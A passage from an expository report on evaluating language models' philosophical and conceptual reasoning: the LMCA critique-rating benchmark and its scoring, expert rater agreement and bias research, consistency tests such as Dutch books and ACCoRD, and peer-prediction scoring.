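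The product also stays the same if a critic who has refuted X adds a worthless objection to Y. The critique then attacks everything that supports Z, so its centrality rises from one third to 1. But it succeeds against only a third of what it attacks, so its strength falls from 1 to one third. The rubric works this way so that a failed extra point does not cancel a successful one, although the failed point may lower the score for correctness.

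Cooper and colleagues use only the product of the centrality and strength scores, because it is often unclear what a critique is attacking. For example, a critique might correctly claim that approval voting violates a requirement but wrongly call that requirement essential. One rater might read this as a weak attack on the central claim that approval voting is a good system, and another as a strong attack on the minor claim that it meets the requirement. Both readings are fair, and both should produce a low product. Raters differed in a similar way on the critique about Alice's tactical vote for A alone. Emery Cooper gave it a centrality of 0.50 and a strength of 0.67, while Lukas Finnveden gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are almost the same, at 0.335 and 0.32, and both raters gave the critique 0.35 overall.

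To choose the overall score, raters start from this product and adjust it for insight, clarity and errors. Good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6. A perfect refutation buried in a confused and inaccurate text might get only 0.5.

The rubric also has rules for common difficulties:

- **Authority:** A critique gains no strength by pointing out that most philosophers reject the position. It has to give a reason for rejecting it.
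- **Generic objections:** Saying that a position doesn't justify its claims normally earns 0 for strength, unless the critique says which claim needs support and why.
- **Points the position already allows for:** If someone recommends a policy for one of its advantages, it is not a strong objection that the policy might also have disadvantages, because everyone knows that already. Naming a serious disadvantage could be.
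- **Familiar objections:** Raters should not mark down an objection because they have heard it before. They should imagine someone who hasn't yet thought of any objections.
- **Ambiguous positions:** If a position has two equally plausible meanings and a critique refutes only one of them, the critique scores very low.

There are several ways to turn the comparison with the experts into a score, and some are misleading. Suppose the experts rated every critique 0 or 1, and a model could tell which was which 80% of the time. If the score were the average squared error, the model would do better by answering 0.17 and 0.83 than by answering 0 and 1, although it would know no more about the critiques. Cooper and colleagues therefore also check whether a model puts two critiques of the same position in the right order. The penalty for a mistake is larger if the expert saw a larger difference between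 the two, so reversing critiques that the expert rated 0.45 and 0.43 adds a penalty of only 0.02. According to Epoch AI, the score on the public leaderboard is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Rating every critique a little too generously does not lower this score.

### Two critiques of one argument

One position in the dataset concerns the gap between "is" and "ought". Many philosophers hold that purely factual premises can never establish a moral conclusion. The position claims to have found a counterexample:

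- One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
- All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
- Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Under this position, both premises are factual, since one is that somebody holds a particular belief and the other is that her beliefs are true.

One critique in the dataset is that the premise about Bertie already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. They all gave it a centrality of 1, because the counterexample would fail if the premise were a moral claim. But the premise only reports Aunt Dahlia's belief that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Someone who thinks that he should stay single, or that nobody has any moral duties, can still accept the premise.

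According to another critique, the "ought" comes from the premise that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. For the argument to work, this premise has to imply that whenever she believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it, which is a sweeping moral claim. The same three raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1. The two critiques have the same structure and share much of their wording, so a model can't distinguish them by style or topic. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, gave the failed critique 0.9.

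Philosophers discussed the same kind of argument long before LMCA. Maitzen (1998), in *Closing the 'Is-Ought' Gap*, examines Toomas Karmo's version, whose premises are that everything Alfie says is true and that Alfie says everyone ought to be sincere. Karmo believes that the gap can't be bridged, but he grants that the second premise is not a moral claim and finds the moral commitment in the first. He would therefore reject the failed critique's reasoning even though he agrees with its conclusion.

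Maitzen thinks Karmo is wrong about the gap and offers this argument to bridge it: some moral statements are true; either no moral statement is true, or torturing babies just for fun is wrong; therefore, torturing babies just for fun is wrong. Maitzen argues that neither premise is a moral statement, which defenders of the gap would dispute. A rater can assess the critiques of Aunt Dahlia's argument without settling that dispute, though it has some relevance. Karmo holds that a sentence such as "Everything Alfie says is true" can count as moral or not depending on what Alfie has said. Maitzen notes that one could reject this idea. Someone who did might be less impressed by the successful critique, but would have no new reason to accept the one that failed.

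### Limits of the design

A model might score well on LMCA without following the arguments. As Cooper and colleagues point out, model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long critiques that the researchers wrote themselves are nearly always strong and have a recognisable style. A model that preferred this style would often be right. Comparing critiques of the same position doesn't remove the problem, because one may come from a researcher and another from a model. Pairs like the two critiques of Aunt Dahlia's argument are a better safeguard, because their style offers few clues to which is stronger.

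Many positions also have too few critiques to compare. In the 2025 version, 163 of the 442 positions had only one critique, and many others had only bad ones. The average has since risen from about 2.2 critiques per position to 2.6, but an extra critique helps little if it is as weak as the others. If nine critiques of a position deserve a score near 0 and one deserves a score near 1, the model's ability to find the good one matters most. Most scoring methods also give weight to how the model rates the nine bad ones, even though the difference between 0.02 and 0.05 means almost nothing.

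Raters sometimes lack the context that is supposed to make their task easier. In one example, the position is that selecting a deaf embryo during fertility treatment is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The critique relies on the view that an act can be wrong only if it is worse for someone. Selecting the embryo does not make the deaf child worse off, because a different embryo would have become a different child. Many people find the critique's premise intuitive, but philosophers have raised serious objections to it. The critique looks fairly strong to a rater who ignores those objections and weaker to one who considers them. Cooper and colleagues try to balance the two approaches but don't always agree on how. The problem would be smaller if the text of the position covered the objections, which fits their claim that context helps.

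In other cases, raters can't avoid the contested conclusion. If a position openly depends on the claim that people should take only one box in Newcomb's problem, and a critique argues that they should take both, a rater who scores the critique's strength is partly taking a side. The same is true of thought experiments that appeal to intuition. Raters judge claims about what is intuitive by combining their own reaction with a guess about the average person's, but people's intuitions often match the conclusions they already hold. Beebee says that philosophers have no agreed method for resolving clashes between intuitions, and that in her experience expert training does not reduce them much.

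Argle and Bargle's disagreement can also reappear in how they score an objection. Both accept that a conflict with common sense counts against Argle's theory, but Bargle might rate that objection's strength at 0.7 and Argle at 0.2. Cooper and colleagues report that strength scores between about 0.2 and 0.8 are the hardest to set objectively, and that raters who differ slightly in this range sometimes can't find a concrete reason for the difference. Scores near 0 or 1 are easier to justify. The claim that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions is therefore most convincing for critiques that clearly fail or clearly succeed, and less convincing for objections that both sides accept but weigh differently.

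## How far do expert raters agree, and what does their agreement show?

Experts who rate the same critique for LMCA seldom give it exactly the same scores. A difference of 0.05 hardly matters, but if two experts often differed by 0.5, matching one of them would show very little about a model. Cooper and colleagues measure the disagreement by scoring one expert's ratings against another's, just as they would score a model's. Disagreement also limits how well a model can do, because it can't match both experts when their ratings differ.

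### Three scoring formulas

The *weighted pairwise ranking error* depends only on how a model orders critiques of the same position. For each pair of critiques, the loss is zero if the model orders them as the expert did. If the model reverses the expert's order, the loss is the difference between the expert's two ratings. If the model rates both the same, the loss is half that difference. The error is the average loss over all pairs for a position, averaged over all positions.

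Suppose an expert rates three critiques 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and a model rates them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2.

| Expert's ratings | Model's ratings | Model's order | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.7 | Wrong | 0.5 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.2 | Right | 0 |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.2 | Right | 0 |

The error for this position is 0.5/3, or about 0.17. A model that rated all three critiques 0.5 would lose half the difference on every pair, for an error of about 0.27, and random guessing would have the same error on average. These errors depend on how far apart the expert's ratings are. In the 2025 version of LMCA, random ratings had an error of only 0.173, because the typical gap between two critiques was smaller than in this example.

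The ranking error ignores positions with only one critique, and it uses only the overall ratings. Cooper and colleagues therefore also use a *custom weighted loss*, which adds up the differences between the model's scores and the expert's:

| Score | Weight of the difference |
|---|---|
| Overall | 0.5 |
| Centrality × strength | 0.2 |
| Correctness | 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0.1 |
| Dead weight | 0.05 |
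| Single issue | 0.05 |

If the expert rated the critique's clarity below 0.5, only the overall and clarity scores count, weighted 0.5 each, because ratings of an argument's strength mean little if the rater couldn't follow it. Emery Cooper and Lukas Finnveden gave the critique about Alice's tactical vote different scores for centrality and strength, but the loss between their ratings is just 0.013 because those two scores count only as a product.

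A more common measure, the average squared difference, rewards hedging. The model in the earlier example can tell ratings of 0 from ratings of 1 with 80% accuracy. If it answers *p* whenever it thinks a critique is good, its expected squared error on those critiques is 0.8(1 − *p*)² + 0.2*p*². Answering 1 gives an error of 0.20, while answering 0.8 gives the minimum, 0.16. Squaring gives large misses disproportionate weight, so the model lowers its expected error by moving towards the middle. In 2025, only a few leading models had a lower squared error than they would have had by giving every critique the dataset's average overall rating, which was a little over 0.3.

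The custom loss uses absolute differences, which removes the reward for hedging in this example. Answering 1 gives an average loss of 0.20, while answering 0.8 gives 0.32. But a model that can't tell good critiques from bad ones still gets a lower loss if its usual rating happens to be close to the experts', which takes little philosophical skill.

The public leaderboard avoids this problem by scoring models on a correlation, which Epoch AI identifies as the Pearson correlation. If *m* and *e* are the model's and the experts' ratings of a critique, and *M* and *E* are their averages over all critiques, the correlation is

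Σ(*m* − *M*)(*e* − *E*) / √[Σ(*m* − *M*)² × Σ(*e* − *E*)²]

For the three critiques above, the correlation is 0.65, or a score of 65. The score would not change if the model halved all its ratings or added 0.2 to each. Unlike the ranking error, the correlation compares critiques of different positions, so a model can score higher by recognising which positions tend to attract good critiques. The ranking error is still used too, for example in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026), which describes an attempt to train a model on the expert ratings.

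### Agreement before and after discussion

By the time of the 2025 paper, three researchers had each rated more than 100 of the critiques that Cooper, the main rater, had rated. The table compares their custom weighted loss with that of OpenAI's GPT-5, the best model Cooper and colleagues tested at the time. All losses are measured against Cooper's first rating of each critique.

| Second rater | Critiques | Second rater's loss | GPT-5's loss on the same critiques |
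|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 ± 0.016 | 0.208 ± 0.018 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 ± 0.023 | 0.204 ± 0.033 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 ± 0.024 | 0.211 ± 0.026 |

All three experts' ratings were closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were, although Kastner's margin of error slightly overlaps GPT-5's. Cooper later changed some of her first ratings after rechecking or discussing them, so the table may overstate how far the experts' considered views differ. Cooper and colleagues concluded that the best models were getting close to expert performance but had not reached it.

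To learn more about the disagreements, they had more people rate a random sample of 52 critiques of 19 positions. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner rated all 52, Lukas Gloor rated 43 and Finnveden rated 23. At first nobody saw anyone else's ratings, and Cooper did not know which critiques were in the sample, though the others usually did. The raters then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and also in writing. The instructions were to change a rating only in response to a point about the texts, not just because others disagreed.

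Cooper and colleagues used the average of everyone's final ratings as the best available estimate of the right answer. On the full sample, the experts' first ratings differed from this average by 0.081 to 0.127, depending on the expert, and their final ratings by 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's loss was 0.169.

This comparison somewhat favours the experts, because each expert's own final ratings are part of the average. With four raters, a person's distance from the average of all four is only three quarters of their distance from the average of the other three. The gap also varies by expert. On the smaller set of critiques that all six people rated, the experts' first ratings were between 0.064 and 0.149 from the final average, and GPT-5's were 0.153 from it. At least one expert therefore started almost as far from the consensus as GPT-5, although the margins of error on so few critiques are wide.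 The experts' first ratings had a much lower ranking error than GPT-5's, at 0.007 to 0.024 against 0.068, but GPT-5's margin of error was 0.07, so this is weak evidence that the experts did better.

Most of the large early disagreements were about how to interpret the position or the critique, or about how much detail a critique needs to count as a refutation. For one blog post, raters disagreed about which of several claims was the main conclusion, so a critique of one of the post's assumptions was central on one reading and a side issue on another. A similar problem arose when a model-written critique made a correct point but then misunderstood it, because raters had to decide how much credit to give for a point that seemed accidental. Disagreements about correctness often happened because a rater had estimated the share of true claims by eye and got it wrong, and the raters settled these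 quickly.

After the discussion, nearly all the large disagreements between any two raters had shrunk to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters largely agreed about the strength of a critique even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was right. This is some of the most direct evidence for the idea behind LMCA, because raters who judged the critique by its conclusion would have disagreed about its strength.

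### Disagreements that remained

Three disagreements stayed large. In one, raters still found each other's interpretations of the text implausible. Another was about a critique of a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The objection was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters disagreed about whether anyone making such a proposal would already have taken this objection into account.

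The third disagreement was about poverty and freedom. According to the position, having no money doesn't make people less free, only less able to use their freedom, because someone is unfree only if other people actively interfere with them. The critique's example is two people who have no legs. One was born that way, and the other was born under a government that picks babies at random and has their legs removed. The government has clearly taken away some of the second person's freedom. But both people live under the same constraint for nearly their whole lives, so according to the critique, it would be odd to call the first person free to walk and the second unfree. The critique's conclusion is that freedom depends on people's situation, not on how they got into it.

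| Rater | Strength | Correctness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emery Cooper | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Alexander Kastner | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Chi Nguyen | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

All four raters agreed that the critique attacks the position's central claim, but they disagreed about how compelling its example is. Someone who already separates freedom from ability can reply that the first person is unable to walk but nobody has made them unfree, which is what the position implies. Someone who doesn't make that distinction may find the reply absurd. This difference in intuition affects several scores, because a claim about what seems odd counts towards both strength and correctness. The custom loss between Cooper's ratings and Oesterheld's is about 0.40 for this critique.

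Cooper and colleagues found that conflicting intuitions caused far less disagreement than different interpretations did, but they acknowledge that other raters might have produced a different result. The example also shows how much a model's measured error can depend on the choice of rater. A model that gave this critique 0.70 would match two experts exactly and be only 0.07 from the average of the four, but 0.35 from the main rater.

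### Why a perfect respondent would score about 85

Cooper and colleagues expect a model with perfect judgement to score only about 85 out of 100 on the leaderboard, because the human ratings contain noise. They base this estimate on how closely the experts agree with one another.

A simple statistical model shows how agreement between experts can imply such a ceiling. Suppose each expert's rating is the true quality of the critique plus a random error, and different experts' errors are unrelated and equally large. A perfect respondent's correlation with an expert is then the square root of two experts' correlation with each other, because only one of the two sets of ratings contains errors. If the experts correlate at 0.72, a perfect respondent would correlate with either of them at about 0.85. On these assumptions, one expert scored against another would get about 72, so a language model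 could do better than a typical expert and still be well below the ceiling.

Averaging several people's ratings cancels some of their errors, so a model can agree with the average more closely than the people agree with one another, which studies of judge models sometimes overlook. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts and two judge models rated emotional support written by language models. For one quality, whether a reply endorsed what the user had said or done, the experts' agreement with each other was only 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge models' agreement with the average of the two experts was at least 0.63 for every quality, but the paper warns against concluding that the models outperformed the experts.

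*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports that 16 experts' ratings had an average correlation of only 0.158 with one another, while a judge model's ratings had a correlation of 0.715 with the experts' average. It treats the difference as a sign that the model is more consistent. A fairer test would compare the model with one expert scored against the average of the other 15. If all pairs of experts agree equally well, that expert's correlation would be about 0.34, so the model would still be ahead, but by much less.

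Averaging offers LMCA little protection, because more than half of its critiques have only one rating. The August 2026 version has 2,140 ratings of 1,461 critiques, so at least 782 critiques have a single rating. Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques.

Estimating the ceiling from expert agreement also assumes that experts do not share errors. If they all tended to undervalue a certain kind of objection, they would agree and the estimated ceiling would be high. A respondent with perfect judgement would then score less than 85, and a model that made the same error could score more. A model that imitated habits only Cooper has would also gain on every critique that only Cooper had rated. A score above 85 would therefore not show that the model judges arguments better than the experts do.

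### A small group with one main rater

The agreement is still informative. Ratings of arguments usually agree only moderately, as Romberg and colleagues note, and researchers commonly attribute this to the task being subjective. Some have questioned whether it makes sense to combine such ratings into a single right answer. Cooper's colleagues came fairly close to her ratings without seeing them, so they must have responded to something in the texts that she also noticed, or applied habits of judgement they share with her.

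The raters may agree partly because they share habits of judgement. They are few, they know one another, and several of them designed the test. Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* (2023) discusses evidence that students' judgements about thought experiments change as they study philosophy. The researchers suggest that most of the change comes from students adopting their teachers' views, often without much deliberation, because many classes require them to know the standard analysis of each case. People with similar training might therefore agree before discussing a case, and people trained elsewhere might disagree with them.

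After discussion, raters may change a rating because a colleague has pointed out something they missed, or they may conform because they don't want to be the only one who disagrees. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, the group's 2025 post announcing the dataset, explains that the dataset keeps the ratings from before and after discussion, with explanations, so other researchers can see which ratings changed and why.

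One result suggests that conformity was not the main cause of the convergence. Before the discussion, and before seeing any other person's ratings, Cooper rechecked nearly all of her ratings of the 52 critiques. This alone reduced their distance to the eventual average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult the ratings of the best judge models, but they seemed to help little beyond the rechecking. Much of her early disagreement with the group therefore seems to have come from oversights she could find by herself. The evidence isn't conclusive, because she could then argue for her revised ratings in the meetings, and her final ratings are part of the average.

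Raters who converge through discussion may also be doing good philosophy. The Brains Blog's *Forming Impressions* suggests that much of philosophy consists of philosophers persuading one another to adopt what they consider better intuitions, and that this can work without anyone being a recognised expert. The ratings alone cannot show whether the intuitions improved or only became more alike. However, three large disagreements remained after seven to eight hours of discussion, so the raters did not simply give way to one another.

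### Whether training protects philosophers from bias

Even if experts agree, they could all be responding to something irrelevant. Philosophers have argued about this since the early 2000s, when experiments began to show that people's reactions to thought experiments depend on things like the order in which they read them. A popular reply, the *expertise defence*, is that the participants were mostly not philosophers, and that training should make philosophers less susceptible. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that this defence requires philosophers' intuitions both to differ from other people's and to be less influenced by irrelevant factors.

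The early tests gave evidence against the defence. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) asked philosophers and other people about the two trolley cases, diverting the trolley and pushing someone in front of it, among other scenarios. Participants were more likely to judge the two acts morally equivalent if they read the pushing case first, and the effect was about as large for philosophers as for other people. The order also influenced which general principles the philosophers later endorsed. Philosophers seemed to be good at fitting their principles to their reactions, even when those reactions depended partly on the order of the cases.

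Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* (2015), finds this result puzzling because philosophers know the trolley problem well and have usually formed a view of it. One would expect them to repeat that view, whether or not they had reached it by good reasoning. Rini argues that the philosophers who did change their answers were probably reporting fleeting or uncertain reactions. Moral philosophers try to build theories on *considered judgements*, John Rawls's term for judgements that are confident, attentive to the facts of the case and stable over time. Philosophers' first reactions might therefore be no better than anyone else's, but they might be better at deciding which reactions to rely on. Rini also notes that the order affected only a minority, 42% of the philosophers and 34% of the ethics specialists, in the test of a principle about harming one person as a means of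 saving others.

*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested several of these possibilities in a larger experiment. It compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Participants also reported whether they already knew the problems, had expertise in them or had held a stable opinion about them.

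One scenario was about a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. Participants chose between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Other participants read about the same options in terms of how many people would die. The wording made a very large difference:

| Participants | Chose the gamble when the options described deaths | Chose the gamble when the options described lives saved |
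|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% |

These figures also include a similar scenario about a nuclear accident. The order of the trolley cases also affected ratings. Across both groups, 24% of participants rated pushing and diverting as equally bad or good if they read about diverting first, compared with 45% if they read about pushing first. Neither being a philosopher nor the enforced delay detectably reduced either effect, although people who had to wait took about twice as long to answer. Philosophers who claimed expertise or a stable opinion were no less affected, but these groups were smaller, so the comparisons were less precise.

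The effect on principles did not hold up as well. The principle about harming one person as a means was endorsed by 59% of philosophers in one order and 62% in the other. Philosophers' reactions to particular cases may therefore be less stable than the general views they build on them, as Rini's argument would suggest.

The psychologist David Mandel has proposed that people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. If so, the wording is relevant, and changing one's choice would be reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same wording should then have had the same effect whenever it appeared, but answers moved towards an even split when people had just read a similar scenario with the opposite wording. Experts on the effects of wording should also have known that the numbers were meant to be exact, but they did no better.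 Schwitzgebel and Cushman say that the results surprised them, and that they still expect some very expert philosophers to be immune.

More recent evidence is slightly more favourable to philosophers. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) tested five kinds of bias in moral philosophers and laypeople. In one scenario, Carl could save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise that would draw it towards him, but the shark would kill a fisherman on the way. Some participants read that the noise would result in the swimmers being saved, and others that it would result in the fisherman being killed. The wording significantly affected laypeople but not philosophers. In a scenario like the one about the disease, the wording affected both groups. The study found no sign of another bias that Tobia and colleagues had reported in philosophers, who judged an act differently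 when they imagined doing it themselves.

Horvath and Wiegmann describe their results more favourably in their article than in their blog post. In the article, excerpted on Ethical Psychology (2021), they call the results "relatively good news" for the expertise defence, because philosophers were less biased than laypeople in two of the five cases. In the blog post, they stress that philosophers were still biased overall, that the overall difference from laypeople was not statistically significant, and that nobody can tell by reflection alone which biases philosophers resist. When Schwitzgebel asked whether they had corrected for running several tests at once, Wiegmann replied that the philosophers' advantage in the shark scenario would not remain statistically significant after such a correction, but that he would still bet on finding it again.

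These experiments test how people react to cases, but LMCA raters mostly judge arguments, which philosophers may be better at. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1991 study by Deanna Kuhn in which philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. LMCA raters also spend several minutes on each critique and often return to it. The experiments are most relevant to critiques like the one about poverty and freedom, where the rating depends heavily on how the rater reacts to a single example.

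Order effects might be widespread. Raters usually see all the critiques of a position in a row. If a devastating critique makes the next one seem weaker than it is, raters who read them in the same order will tend to make the same mistake, and so will agree even though they are wrong. Giving each rater the critiques in a different random order would show how large the effect is.

Random orders would not reveal a bias that a rater brings to every critique. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, found that experts' judgements about free will varied with their personality. Someone whose temperament inclines them towards one side of that debate will probably still favour it when they recheck a rating a month later. Cooper can therefore catch oversights by rechecking her own work, but not a lasting bias like this. Independent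 ratings from people with different temperaments and philosophical views would be a better test.

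## What can be checked without experts or answers?

A tester without an answer key or expert raters can still ask a model several related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. Suppose one copy of a model gives a 30% probability to the claim that fish feel pain, and another copy gives 40% to the claim that fish feel pain and angling is therefore wrong. The tester can spot the mistake without knowing anything about fish, because the second claim can't be true unless the first is, so it can't be more probable.

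### A pair of bets that loses whatever happens

One way to measure the mistake is to treat each probability as a price. Call the claim about pain A and the claim about angling B. A model that gives A a probability of 30% should be willing to sell, for $0.30, a ticket that pays $1 if A is true. If it gives "A and B" 40%, it should also be willing to pay $0.40 for a ticket that pays $1 if both are true. Someone who offers the model both trades is certain to make money from it:

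| What is true | Model's result on the A ticket | Model's result on the "A and B" ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −$0.70 | +$0.60 | −$0.10 |
| A but not B | −$0.70 | −$0.40 | −$1.10 |
| Not A | +$0.30 | −$0.40 | −$0.10 |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a Dutch book exists against a set of probabilities exactly when they are incoherent, meaning that no single probability distribution fits them all. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains that this is useful for testing models because if a model's answers allow no Dutch book, no other test of the same answers can show that they conflict. The bets are used only to measure coherence, so the test works even on questions where nobody could ever settle a bet, such as whether angling is wrong.

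*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence as the largest profit a bettor can guarantee when the tickets traded have a total face value of $1. In the example, the bettor would trade half a ticket of each kind and make at least $0.05. This profit also measures how far the answers are from being coherent, because moving both probabilities to 35% would remove the conflict and change each by 0.05.

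Preferences can conflict too. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A should be willing to pay a little for each swap, and after three swaps will have the original item and less money. Andrews describes Afriat's theorem that a person's choices on a budget pass a certain consistency test exactly when a single scale of value could explain them all.

### How ACCoRD works

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) applies this idea to conceptual questions. Each item is a constraint that a model's answers ought to satisfy, such as the rule that "A and B" can't be more probable than A. Some constraints apply to numerical probabilities and others to how a model ranks options. Cooper and colleagues had language models generate the constraints, then filtered them with a series of automated checks. Close to 14,000 constraints remained, covering 18 types. The researchers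 then checked and approved 567 of these by hand (about 4%), and only those count towards the Conceptual Reasoning Index.

Separate copies of the model answer the related questions, so no copy can adjust one answer to fit another. Andrews and Sarkar asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B for 14 related probabilities about a share's return on the next trading day, and the incoherence almost vanished when they asked for all 14 at once. But people usually ask a model one question at a time, and those who ask different questions don't see each other's answers.

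A faulty constraint would penalise a model for being right, so it is worth checking constraints by hand. Some errors are easy to catch. In similar work on forecasting, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) used a language model to reject sets of questions in which, for example, the supposed negation of a question was not its exact opposite. Constraints on conceptual questions are harder to check because people can disagree about whether one claim implies another. A constraint might require that "this system has moral status" be at least as probable as "this system is conscious". A model whose answers imply that some conscious beings have no moral status could then be penalised even though its answers are consistent. Constraints that depend only on the meaning of words such as "and" or "not" avoid this problem.

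### Whether consistency predicts accuracy

Forecasting questions whose answers are now known can be used to test whether consistent models are also more accurate. Paleka and colleagues used 242 questions from prediction platforms and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles, all resolved by late August 2024. They turned these into sets of related questions covering ten logical rules, and gave them to forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

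Their main measure is also a guaranteed betting profit, but against a market maker whose prices make errors near 0 and 1 more costly. If *p* is the probability of an event and *q* the probability that it won't happen, the violation is

−2 ln[√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)]

This is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. Answers of 50% and 60% are off by ten percentage points and give a violation of about 0.01. Answers of 89% and 1% are also off by ten points, but the violation is about 0.057. The larger penalty makes sense because the 89% answer implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen, while the other answer puts that chance at 1%.

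They compared each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no). A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Rule | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
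| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Of the ten rules, the one about conditional probabilities best predicted forecasters' accuracy, perhaps because satisfying it requires understanding how two events are connected. Some of the correlation between consistency and accuracy arises because better models do better at most things. The forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the figures for all ten rules. There were few forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues left out any that did worse than answering 50% every time.

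Andrews and Sarkar found a closer relationship in 2026. They asked 15 models for the same 14 probabilities about shares on 100 occasions, and the models' ranking by coherence had a correlation of 0.91 with their ranking by accuracy. Coherence separated the models much more sharply than accuracy did, with guaranteed profits ranging from 0.002 to 0.199 and Brier scores only from 0.197 to 0.216. These results come from one narrow kind of question, and nobody can repeat the comparison with questions about free will, because measuring accuracy requires known answers.

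To make a forecaster more consistent, Paleka and colleagues built a program that asks a model a question and some related ones, then moves the answers to the nearest consistent set. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rule that the program enforced, but they were not reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

An inconsistency shows that something needs to change, but not which answer is closer to the truth. Suppose a model gives an event 50% and its negation 60%. The program makes these consistent by changing them to about 45% and 55%. If each forecast is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, this improves the total score by about 0.01 whatever happens, the same amount as the violation. But if the event happens, the forecast for the event itself is worse at 45% than it was at 50%.

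Improving a model's accuracy may do more for its consistency than the reverse. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment by Chandak and colleagues, who trained a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions. The model became more consistent, even though the training did not reward consistency directly.

### Larger models are not always more consistent

Several results from 2026 suggest that consistency doesn't improve steadily as models grow. GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was the most coherent of the 15 models in Andrews and Sarkar's test, even though the others included much newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Andrews and Sarkar had picked it for closer study because it looked unusually coherent in early trials, and they don't know whether the ranking would hold for other kinds of questions or instructions.

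*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) found no clear relationship between model size and most measures of coherence across nine models. One of its tests uses two-step questions, such as "Where was the author of *Frankenstein* born?" A model that can answer this should be at least as confident about the easier question "Where was Mary Shelley born?" Confidence was measured by asking each question 16 times and counting how often the answers agreed. In the main experiment, on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, confidence was lower on the easier question 31% of the time.

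Larger models can even be less consistent than smaller ones. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned to predict text but had no further training as assistants. They tested whether the models satisfied constraints on negation, mutually exclusive claims and paraphrases, and larger models systematically satisfied some of these less often than smaller ones. This may not carry over to the assistants people use, which have had a great deal of further training.

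### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Testers can also compare the answers of different respondents. One way is reciprocal scoring, which the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used to reward forecasters for predicting one another's long-range estimates. If the others' median estimate of a risk is 3%, a participant who predicted 4% earns more than one who predicted 10%. This encourages accuracy only if participants expect the others' estimates to tend towards the truth. A participant who has a good argument for 10%, but expects the others to miss it and say 3%, earns more by saying 3%. Copies of one language model might also predict each other well just because they share habits.

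Peer prediction rewards a respondent whose answer helps someone else predict another respondent's answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it for language models. A separate model, which they call the expert, first estimates how likely it is that respondent T would give the answer T actually gave. The expert then sees respondent S's answer to the same question and makes a new estimate. S's reward is

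ln P(T's answer, given S's answer) − ln P(T's answer)

If S's answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 40%, S scores ln 2, or about 0.69. If the estimate falls from 20% to 10%, S loses the same amount. Every respondent takes a turn in each role. Agreeing scores nothing if the agreement was predictable. For example, when everyone always answers "yes", the expert already expects S's "yes", so the estimate doesn't change.

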